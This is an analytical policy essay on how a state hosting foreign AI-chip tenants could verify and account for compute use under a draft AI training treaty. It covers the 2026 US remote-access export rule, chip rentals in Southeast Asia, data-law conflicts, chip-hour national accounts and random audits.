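Most of what the public knows about foreign tenants comes from one dispute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that since November 2023 suppliers have also needed a licence to send such chips to companies outside China whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. A Chinese developer's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore couldn't buy the chips unless the supplier had a licence, but it could rent them from somebody else.

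US officials had long held that renting computing power was not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that the export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through a grid or a cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Officials reasoned that an export requires goods, software or technology to leave the country, whereas a cloud customer only uses a machine that stays where it is. In May 2025 the bureau warned suppliers that they could need a licence if they knew a cloud company's chips would train AI for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but ordinary commercial training remained lawful.

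The Wall Street Journal described one such rental in June 2025. That March, four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their company had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. It had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore, but as checks there became stricter, it set up a Malaysian company with local directors. If each server held eight chips, a common arrangement, the job used about 2,400 chips. A Malaysian official who looked only at the contract would have seen a domestic customer. Monitoring the data center's network connection would not have detected the training data coming in, because the engineers brought it on hard drives.

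In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to a data center in Jakarta. An American server company had sold them to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms operator, which had found a tenant for them, the Shanghai AI company INF Tech. This closely fits the imaginary job, with Indonesia as State A, China as State B and the United States as State D. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia. The articles relied partly on unnamed sources. The deals they described were legal, so the companies had less reason to hide them than smugglers would.

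#### Megaspeed and Kimi K3

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, had helped Chinese companies get around the export rules. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia for chips, some of which may have ended up in China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a suspicion that the company sold Chinese customers remote access to chips. Moving restricted chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but most remote access was not. No public finding has established that Megaspeed did either, and Nvidia said in 2025 that it had found no sign of diversion.

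In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later the bureau's enforcement staff began a review, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays an August Bloomberg report. The staff were listing the countries where black markets moved chips into China and, separately, those where Chinese firms used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because most of the rentals it covered were legal.

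By November, Chinese companies expected the US government to restrict the rentals. International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 12 November that a large Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity abroad and that smaller AI laboratories were considering deals with providers in Southeast Asia. A host country's list of tenants could change so quickly that a declaration State A filed in October might have been badly out of date by December.

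#### What host governments said they knew

The host governments' public statements were mostly about goods and domestic law, and gave little sign that officials knew what the chips were computing. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers in the fraud case against three men accused of misleading suppliers had gone to Malaysia. He said the government did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. In June 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry responded to the story about the engineers with suitcases by saying it was still checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken a Malaysian law. In October 2025 Singapore's police confirmed that they were investigating Megaspeed, also under domestic law.

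Malaysia had no evident reason to know about the rental beforehand, though officials may know more than they say during an investigation. Its trade rules at the time did not require a data center to report a foreign customer's training run, and the permit it introduced a month later covers the movement of chips, not their use. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia had a general duty to enforce American export rules. A government in that position can truthfully say that it did not know and was not required to find out.

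### The US rule of November 2026

The United States has now put the duty to find out on suppliers and data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November, before the government had considered public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The rule still does not treat renting as an export. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides a significant amount of computing to certain foreign companies. US export law counts a change in a chip's use or user as a transfer even when the chip stays in the same country, so the rule can also apply to hardware that left the United States years ago. The Wiley alert concludes that the 2009 position still holds in part but is now much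 narrower.

#### Which tenants it covers

A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a Country Group D:5 country. D:5 is the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which CyberScoop puts at more than 20, including China, Iran and North Korea. The Malaysian company in the suitcase case would therefore have been covered if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. The rule also includes indirect access, so it still applies when a company gets access through a reseller.

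A treaty could use this test to decide which country is State B, since most companies have one headquarters and one ultimate parent. But the parent can be hard to find. The bureau expects data centers and exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership, where they face the same problems with shell companies and unverified owners that weaken know-your-customer checks. A group can also apparently leave the category by moving its headquarters to Singapore, if no parent remains in a listed country, even when its staff and work stay the same.

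#### The threshold in chips

Computing becomes significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. If the formats give different results, the highest counts. TPP therefore avoids the number-format problem that complicates counting FLOP.

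The rule adds up the TPP of all the chips involved, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would perform this much computing in 90 days:

758 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3×10^24 FLOP

That is more than twice the draft treaty's limit, which the same chips would reach in about 39 days. Renting them for the quarter would cost $3.3 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also reach the threshold. The developer from State B, with 2,000 H100s, is well above it.

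TPP measures how much computing a customer can use at once, regardless of how long the rental lasts. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s for a year would stay under the threshold but could perform 8.7×10^24 operations, nearly nine times the treaty limit. A customer that rented 1,000 H100s for a single day would exceed the threshold but could perform only about 3×10^22 operations. The measure suits an export agency, which has to decide about hardware before anyone uses it, but a treaty that limits training runs would also have to measure how long the hardware is used.

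#### Linked data centers

An operator can't avoid the rule just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether the government would count them together, and whether to keep the machines that serve covered customers separate.

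The definition could miss a customer that rents 500 H100s from each of two unrelated providers, because the providers' sites would not normally be linked. The bureau's introduction is also unclear on whether two unrelated Chinese tenants with 500 H100s each would together put one data center over the threshold. It refers to supplying "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in another. The answer could determine whether an operator with many small Chinese customers needs a licence.

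#### What a supplier has to know

The licence requirement depends on the supplier's "knowledge" at the time of the transaction. Deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence, as in the 2024 proposal on customer checks. An exporter therefore takes a risk if it sells chips to the provider from State C without asking about the provider's customers, but has a much better defence if it asked properly and received a convincing lie.

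Later holders of the chips also have duties. If the provider starts with local customers and then takes on the developer from State B, the owner or operator of the data center must get a licence before crossing the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster adds that putting a US-made chip inside a foreign-made server makes no difference, because the usual exception for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply.

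Data centers already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Data centers that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that Washington expects to rely on its control over future chip shipments, probably because an existing rental may involve no new transfer that it could license.

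This system could also give the exporting state better information than the host has. A provider on State A's campus that wants to keep serving the developer has to apply to Washington and show who the customer is. State A would learn nothing from the application unless the provider or Washington chose to share it.

#### Exemptions and the five countries

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The bureau does not consider them the same kind of security threat. But some of the largest Chinese users of recommender systems, such as ByteDance, also develop language models, and both kinds of work can run on the same chips. The operator may have to rely on the tenant to say which it is running, because none of the studies of power readings and chip counters tested whether a provider could tell the two apart.

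A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to anyone in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company in Malaysia would therefore be able to get new chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor.

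The rule also puts pressure on host governments. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. No other measure in force comes closer to penalising a state for what private tenants do on its territory. But it is a threat by one government and creates no obligation in international law. It is also unclear from the bureau's summary whether a country counts as tolerating evasion if its officials never looked for it.

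#### Objections to the rule

Critics doubt that the bureau has the authority for the rule. Stanciuc noted in August that the bureau's powers had developed around the movement of physical goods, so it was unclear whether it could police cloud deals at all. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power, but the Senate had not. The rule avoids part of this problem by regulating the chips instead of the rental contract. Its legal basis is stronger for a new shipment than for chips that a foreign company has owned for years.

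Critics have also objected to how the government made the rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The government also skipped the usual round of public comment, so the industry could not point out ambiguities, such as the one about unrelated tenants, before the rule took effect.

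Other complaints concern fairness and enforcement. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence for choosing those five, and questions whether new licences will achieve more than better enforcement of the old ones would. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. Operators have reason to worry about those statements, since many accepted Chinese tenants when the government's published position was that providing cloud computing was not an export.

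The objection about evidence is reasonable, but the Malaysian and Indonesian rentals show that the rule addresses a real practice. Its effect on that practice is much less certain, because a few weeks after the rule came into force, nobody outside the government could know how many tenants had applied for licences, left, or hidden their owners better.

### A campus with state backing: Stargate UAE

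Host governments in Southeast Asia mostly stood apart from the deals, but in Abu Dhabi the host's leaders are directly involved. In May 2025 the Emirati technology group G42 announced that it would build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the American companies OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and the partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser, and the Emirati state investment fund Mubadala owns part of the company.

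The four-state problem is simpler here, because the main tenant and the operators are based in the United States, which also exports the chips. The United States has more ways than the UAE to learn what happens on the campus. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42, on condition that G42 met security and reporting requirements. That shipment alone would nearly match the capacity of State A's whole campus. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restores licence requirements for several older country groups, including the UAE's, so future shipments will also need approval.

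State backing alone does not make OpenAI's training runs the conduct of the UAE, but it weakens any claim that the government had no way to ask about them. The UAE approved the site, has a stake in the company that builds it and could write reporting duties into the lease.

A foreign tenant can also have tenants of its own. The two governments said in 2025 that American companies would use the campus to offer cloud services across the region. A company in Kenya or India might then rent chips in Abu Dhabi from an American provider, and each such customer adds another State B. If the agreement assigned responsibility by the location of the chips, the UAE would have to declare all of that work, though the United States could more easily demand the records.

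### Laws that pull in opposite directions

Another country may forbid a willing provider from helping State A. The conflict is sharpest over the contents of a customer's files. Different rules apply to bills and other business records.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant or order can make an American provider hand over data it controls, wherever it stores the data. If State C is the United States, it could obtain a tenant's files from a server in State A without asking State A. But the law is unsuitable for a compute declaration. Investigators normally use it in criminal cases and need grounds for suspicion, so they could not use it to get a routine quarterly report on every customer. It also doesn't oblige the provider to decrypt files for which it has no key, and with confidential computing the provider usually has no key.

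State A could run into American law when it asks the same provider for the same files. US law generally bars providers from giving the contents of customers' communications and stored files directly to a foreign government, unless that government has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia do. The bar is much weaker for records that don't reveal contents, such as names, bills and chip-hours. State A could therefore ask an American provider who rented the 2,000 chips and for how long, but might not be able to get the training code.

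Article 36 of China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the government's approval. A separate law has a similar rule for personal information. If a developer renting compute in State A has its headquarters in Beijing and State A's police want its training logs, Article 36 covers the copy in Beijing, but its wording does not cover a copy on the server in State A. State A therefore has a strong reason to require tenants to keep certain records on its territory for a fixed time. The engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur took their model-training results home, and a Malaysian official would then have needed Beijing's permission to see that copy.

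Under the Chinese rule, the government decides whether to approve a disclosure, so a refusal is the government's own act. This is useful for a compute agreement because China could not then say that the developer was a private company whose records were beyond its reach.

The European Union limits foreign orders too. Under Article 48 of its data protection regulation, a foreign court order for personal data is generally enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement. Governments already have agreements for exchanging evidence in criminal cases, but the process is slow. A 2013 review for the White House found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a request. A state that has to file a quarterly declaration would need a faster channel. A compute agreement could create one by listing the records that governments must exchange and overriding conflicting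 secrecy laws for those records only.

### Data embassies

Sometimes the host state has promised not to inspect a foreign tenant's premises without permission. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed that Estonia could keep copies of important state databases in a Luxembourg government data center. Estonia wanted its land, population and court records to survive a cyberattack or an invasion. The agreement makes Estonia's part of the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter or search it without Estonia's permission. People call the facility a data embassy, although it is not part of a diplomatic mission and needed its own treaty.

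Estonia's servers pose no difficulty for a limit on AI training, because they are few and hold backup copies. A large AI cluster with the same protection would. Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that could allow one. It provides for three arrangements:

| Arrangement in the Saudi draft | Who uses the data center | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private hub | A foreign government, for its own purposes | That government's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
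| Extended hub | A company that operates under an agreement between the two governments | The foreign state's |
| Virtual hub | Customers of a provider in Saudi Arabia | The law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia has designated, for the customers' content |

The idea makes commercial sense. A European bank might use a Saudi data center if European law continued to protect its files, and a government with little electricity could run its own AI where power is cheap. But the draft would leave a gap in any agreement that assigns duties by territory. Saudi Arabia would host the chips but might have given up the legal power to demand records about them. The foreign state would have that power but could argue that the machines were outside its territory.

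The host can still count chips when they pass through customs, meter the electricity that enters the building and measure how much data goes in and out. Luxembourg could do all of this without entering Estonia's data embassy. State A could use such records to declare the capacity of a data embassy and estimate how busy it had been. It could not check the guest's records, and inspectors from a treaty body would need the guest state's consent as well as State A's.

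State A should settle which state must explain the chips' use before it grants the protection. Its agreement with the guest state could make the guest responsible for declaring how the chips were used, require it to admit treaty inspectors, and let State A disconnect the power if the guest refused. Without those terms, State A might have to report a cluster as large as the one its biggest tenant leases and explain that it had given up the right to ask what was inside.

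## Adding up a national account of compute use

Once State A has gathered what it can from its providers and from other governments, it has to combine the records into one account for the whole country. The most practical unit is the chip-hour, meaning one chip available for one hour. Baker and colleagues point out that the industry already bills in chip-hours and that inspectors could count them with electricity meters on each server. State A multiplies its declared chips by the hours in the quarter, then shows where those hours went:

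**declared chip-hours = recorded use by category + idle time + unexplained remainder**

State A's 1,000,000 H100-equivalents supply 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days. In the imaginary quarter below, officials can explain 98% of them.

| Line of the account | Chip-hours (millions) | Share | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared capacity | 2,160 | 100% | Chip register, with installation dates |
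| Serving models to users | 972 | 45% | Bills and counts of requests |
| Training and research | 691 | 32% | Bills, customers' statements and telemetry |
| Work other than AI | 108 | 5% | Customers' statements |
| Idle, in repair or not yet installed | 346 | 16% | Power meters, repair logs and delivery notes |
| Unexplained remainder | 43 | 2% | Subtraction |

State A finds the remainder by subtraction, so every mistake elsewhere in the account changes it. If officials overstate recorded use, the remainder shrinks and a hidden job can go unnoticed. If they understate it, the remainder grows and an honest country appears to have undisclosed use.

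### How the figures go wrong

Chip counts go out of date quickly. By official figures, China's AI computing capacity grew 16% in three months, from 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026 (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026) to 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June (*China plans to quadruple computing power for AI*). One EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. If State A's fleet grew steadily at the same rate, an account based on the number of chips on the first day would leave out the work of about 80,000 chips, four times the remainder in the table. State A therefore needs to know when each chip started or stopped work.

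Many chips that a country owns are not yet running. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were probably in operation. The rest were on their way to data centers or waiting to be installed. State A can list such chips on the idle line of its account, and an inspector can confirm that they are still in their boxes.

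Import records are a poor substitute for a register, because some chips are later moved abroad. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. A country that estimated its capacity from import records could have to explain the use of chips that had already left.

Even the definition of the unit can cause disagreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines an H100-equivalent by speed on 16-bit numbers, whereas Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses 8-bit numbers. A chip that runs no faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones counts for half as much under Epoch's definition, so two accurate inventories of the same building could differ by a factor of two.

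#### Billed hours and computing hours

Bills show how long a customer had the chips, which may be much longer than it used them. If a tenant reserves 2,000 chips for 90 days but runs jobs on only 60 of those days, its bill shows 4.32 million chip-hours, of which 1.44 million were idle. If State A copies the bill into its account, it records those idle hours as use and would have no reason to notice an undeclared job run during them. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would continuously measure total chip use at registered clusters, as Scher and colleagues propose, so State A could compare the bills with independent measurements.

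A busy chip can also do much less work than its bill suggests. Baker and colleagues put the range of utilisation at below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They propose checking a declared job by working out how many chip-hours it should have needed:

**chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)**

For a training run of 10^25 operations on H100s, a verifier who assumes 50% utilisation, which good developers commonly achieve, would accept 5.6 million chip-hours. If the developer's software was inefficient and the run took 10 million chip-hours, the other 4.4 million would go into the remainder even though nobody had broken a rule.

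The verifier could avoid this by assuming 28% utilisation, which would explain all 10 million hours. But then a developer with efficient software could finish the declared run in 5.6 million hours and use the other 4.4 million for a secret one. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a strict assumption may leave honest operators unable to account for their chips. They suggest assuming a level of efficiency that operators can reach in practice, and helping those who fall short of it.

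Developers also repeat calculations on purpose, because storing every intermediate result would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5×10^25. An account kept in operations would show a large gap unless it had a rule for repeated work. This is another reason to keep the national account in chip-hours and convert to operations only when estimating how much computation could fit in a gap.

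#### Resold capacity

The campus's foreign reseller rents 15,000 chips for the whole quarter, or 32.4 million chip-hours. These hours appear on the provider's bill to the reseller and again on the reseller's bills to its customers. If State A counts both, it overstates recorded use by 1.5% of national capacity, and the remainder in the table appears to fall from 2% to 0.5%.

In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. When Epoch AI estimates how much computing each AI developer uses, it leaves out capacity that the owner's group has rented to others.

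Compute use is harder to assign when a cloud company runs a developer's model and sells access to it, because either company could claim that use. Epoch AI found that the choice between them could change its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%. State A can settle the question by assigning each chip-hour to whoever ran the job, and can count every hour only once by matching bills by machine and time.

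### What could fit in the remainder

The 43.2 million unexplained chip-hours equal 20,000 chips working for the whole quarter. At 40% utilisation, they could perform:

20,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6×10^25 FLOP

How serious this is depends on the size of training run the agreement is trying to rule out. The largest run in Epoch AI's public summary of its data is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But strong models can also need much less. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's statement that most of its models use no more than 10^26 operations, including the training that follows the main run, and that many use considerably less. A reply to the post notes that the statement covers most of the models Anthropic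 released in 2026, so its largest may have used more.

| Size of training run | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of State A's 1,000,000 | Share of a state with 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 (limit in the draft treaty) | 325 | 0.03% | 0.65% |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 0.32% | 6.5% |
| 10^26 (ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models) | 32,500 | 3.2% | 65% |
| 5×10^26 (Grok 4) | 162,000 | 16% | More than the whole fleet |
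| 10^27 (about the size of GPT-6 Astra) | 325,000 | 32% | More than the whole fleet |

These comparisons are approximate because developers rarely publish their totals. For some closed models, Epoch AI has inferred the amount of training from test scores.

A remainder of 2% would rule out a secret run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in State A that quarter, but would leave room for six runs of 10^25 operations, or one run about as large as some of Anthropic's recent models may have needed. The 15,000 resold chips on the campus could supply about 4.6×10^25 operations in a quarter, so a run of 10^26 would take them about 195 days.

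The same percentage therefore represents very different amounts of compute in different countries. In the state with 50,000 chips, a 2% remainder is only 1,000 chips, which could perform about 3×10^24 operations in the quarter. That is too little for a run of 10^25, though still three times the draft treaty's limit. An agreement that allowed every country the same percentage would let the countries with the most chips hide the most compute. A fixed allowance in chip-hours would be fairer to the other parties, although a large country would find it much harder to meet.

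State A would have to explain all but 0.03% of its chip-hours to rule out a run of 10^24 by accounting alone. The errors from growth, idle rentals and uncertain efficiency are far larger than 0.03%. backslashN sees the low figures for Anthropic's models as bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and the arithmetic supports this. A national balance works best against the biggest projects and becomes less useful as developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

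If State A failed to explain 2% of its compute use in each of four quarters, the unexplained total would be about 2.5×10^26 operations, half the size of the Grok 4 training run. Officials who reset the count each quarter could miss a project that ran all year, so they should keep a record, from quarter to quarter, of which machines the unexplained hours came from.

### Many small jobs or one large one

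An unexplained remainder shows that records are missing, often for ordinary reasons. For example, 5,000 university groups and small firms might each have rented four of the 20,000 unexplained chips in State A without saying what they used them for. Each tenant could have performed about 1.2×10^22 operations in the quarter, less than a fiftieth of the draft treaty's limit on training. A failed logging system or an inefficient developer could leave the same gap.

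Bayes' rule, which gives the proper way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how little the size of the remainder reveals. Suppose State A's treaty partners think there is a 1% chance that someone in the country ran a banned job last quarter. They would expect a 2% remainder in 80% of quarters without such a job, because records are always patchy, and in every quarter with one. After seeing the remainder, they should put the chance of a banned job at:

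(0.01 × 1) ÷ (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose all the unexplained hours came from 20,000 chips in one closely linked cluster. Thousands of unrelated customers would hardly ever produce that pattern. If it occurs in 2% of quarters without a banned job and in 50% of quarters with one, the same calculation gives about 20%. These inputs are invented, but any plausible values would point in the same direction. A 20% chance easily justifies sending inspectors, though it is far from proof.

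Timing matters for the same reason. The 43.2 million hours could equally represent 18 days' use of the entire 100,000-chip campus, enough for a run of about 6×10^25 FLOP. At the largest sites, even a short gap matters. Epoch AI's public summary lists a data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, with the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just over four days. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected one Microsoft site to be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs each month by the end of 2027.

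State A could make the unexplained chips less worrying by showing that they could not have been used together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and only slow ones to the outside. A pod could still serve users, but State A could not easily combine several pods for one training run. About 130 H100s running at peak 16-bit speed could reach the draft treaty's limit in a quarter, so a pod of 128 would fall just short. If all 20,000 chips were in such pods, inspectors could largely rule out a single hidden run that quarter.

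That reasoning holds only while training needs fast connections, which may change. The same paper warns that advances in distributed training, which spreads one job across separate clusters, could make limits on connections ineffective. Epoch AI sees wider distribution as one way for developers to keep scaling up training runs once they no longer want to lengthen them. Reinforcement learning also suits separate sites, because most of the machines can work through tasks independently and send back only the results.

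Even if slow connections halved the efficiency of the 20,000 chips, together they could still perform about 3×10^25 operations, 30 times the draft treaty's limit, without any one pod looking suspicious. A scattered remainder is therefore only moderately reassuring. State A would also want records of traffic between sites, to see whether supposedly unrelated customers kept exchanging data.

### Random audits

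An account can balance and still be wrong if customers lied about what they used the compute for. If a tenant describes a training run as customer service, the remainder doesn't grow, because State A still counts the hours, but in the wrong category. To find such lies, officials need to audit randomly chosen customers, comparing their statements with bills, telemetry and a sample of the work itself.

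Suppose State A has 1,000 large customers, five of them misreport their work, and officials audit 100. The chance that all five escape is:

(900/1000) × (899/999) × (898/998) × (897/997) × (896/996) ≈ 0.59

The audit therefore has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five customers that misreport. If the same five kept misreporting and officials drew a new sample every quarter, the chance would rise to 88% over a year. To reach 95% in a single quarter, officials would have to audit about 450 customers.

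These figures assume that an audit always exposes a false statement. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching anyone in one quarter falls from 41% to about 23%. If only one customer is lying, a sample of 100 has a 10% chance of including that customer.

State A can improve the odds by taking customers' size into account. The developer that leases 60,000 chips on the campus controls 6% of national capacity, so officials should audit it every time. They can then draw a random sample from the remaining customers, with larger ones more likely to be chosen.

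Small customers need some checking too, in case several of them are a single customer. Baker and colleagues consider excusing small users from a duty to store their data, but would still check the identities of a sample to confirm they are as small as they seem. The same check would help State A decide whether its remainder consists of 5,000 separate groups with four chips each.

Officials who find no misreporting in an audit can say that widespread lying is unlikely, but not that nobody lied. If 28 of the 1,000 customers were misreporting, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. When officials find a discrepancy they can't resolve, Baker and colleagues suggest that they ask for clarification and then sample that customer or site more heavily.

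### What governments count now

State A would have to build most of this system from scratch. Governments already collect statistics on data centers, but mainly to plan electricity supplies or promote industry.

The European Union has the most extensive reporting duty. A 2024 European Commission regulation requires operators to send information about each data center to a European database. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the duty starts at 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. At Epoch AI's estimate of about 1,450 watts per H100, including its share of the server and other equipment, that is about 340 chips. A site just below the threshold could perform a run of about 10^24 operations in a quarter without having to report anything.

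The European data include energy, water and the reuse of waste heat. Operators also report the capacity of their computing equipment, but only for equipment installed after 6 June 2024, according to EUDCA, the industry's European association. Operators do not have to report when a tenant switches from serving a model to training one.

Even for these simpler figures, many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data in the first round of reports, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*. Outsiders have also had difficulty checking the results. Papaevangelou asked the European Commission for data on individual sites, then narrowed the request to anonymised records after the Commission raised concerns about commercial confidentiality. In March 2026 the Commission invited comments on a plan to use the database for sustainability ratings (European Commission,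 2026). This would give operators a stronger reason to report carefully but would not show what the computers were being used for.

The United States is still testing its survey of data centers. In March 2026 its energy statistics agency, the EIA (2026), announced three voluntary pilot surveys covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It asked each company about at least one data center, including its electricity use, site, servers and cooling. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA described the pilots as a step towards a mandatory national survey. The questions on servers and the type of data center could help with the capacity side of State A's account, but the agency doesn't mention any questions about customers or their jobs in its descriptions. US export rules also define an official unit of chip performance, the TPP, but the government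 does not appear to publish a national total in that unit.

China publishes a national total, which was 1,882 EFLOPS at the end of March 2026. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), this figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers, so it equals about 1.9 million H100s. South China Morning Post's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) cautions that this measure counts simpler calculations than the Top500 list of supercomputers does, so it gives much higher numbers. The five-year plan aims for 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, or nearly 10 million H100s.

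Outsiders can roughly check the Chinese total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put China's share of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 at about 10%. A tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 2 million, close to the official figure, although the dates and number formats don't match exactly.

China also has the closest thing to a national system for tracking compute use. CGTN reports that a national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing has connected 1,370 of the country's 1,880 EFLOPS, or 73%. The unconnected 27% is equivalent to more than 500,000 H100s. Such a platform has to know which machines are free to send work to them, so it could probably supply much of the figure for idle compute in a national account. But the published figure covers only connected capacity and gives no breakdown of the jobs.

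Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) describes a move from counting operations per second to measuring use by the number of tokens that customers consume. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and companies charge for them. A token count would help State A fill in the line for serving users, but the state would also need to know which models produced the tokens, because a larger model does more computing for each one. Counting tokens sold to customers would also leave out the compute used for training.

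For now, the most detailed public estimates of who uses AI chips come from outside government. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines power figures, company accounts and reports about data centers to estimate how much computing five leading developers use. It estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that roughly half of its computing that year went to serving users and half to research and training. The 90% range for that total is 1.25 million to 2.19 million, a spread nearly as large as State A's entire fleet.

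## When "we did not know" is an acceptable answer

Any account State A produces will have gaps, likely including one for the 15,000 chips that the foreign reseller rents. Suppose another party to the agreement suspects that someone used those chips to train a banned model, and State A replies that it did not know. The law on whether that reply is acceptable starts with a case about a minefield.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

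On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine in Albanian waters, and the *Volage* struck another while towing her. The explosions killed 44 sailors and injured 42. The British navy had swept the channel in 1944 and found no mines when it checked in 1945, so someone had laid these mines recently. Three weeks after the explosions, British minesweepers cut 22 mines from their moorings in the same place.

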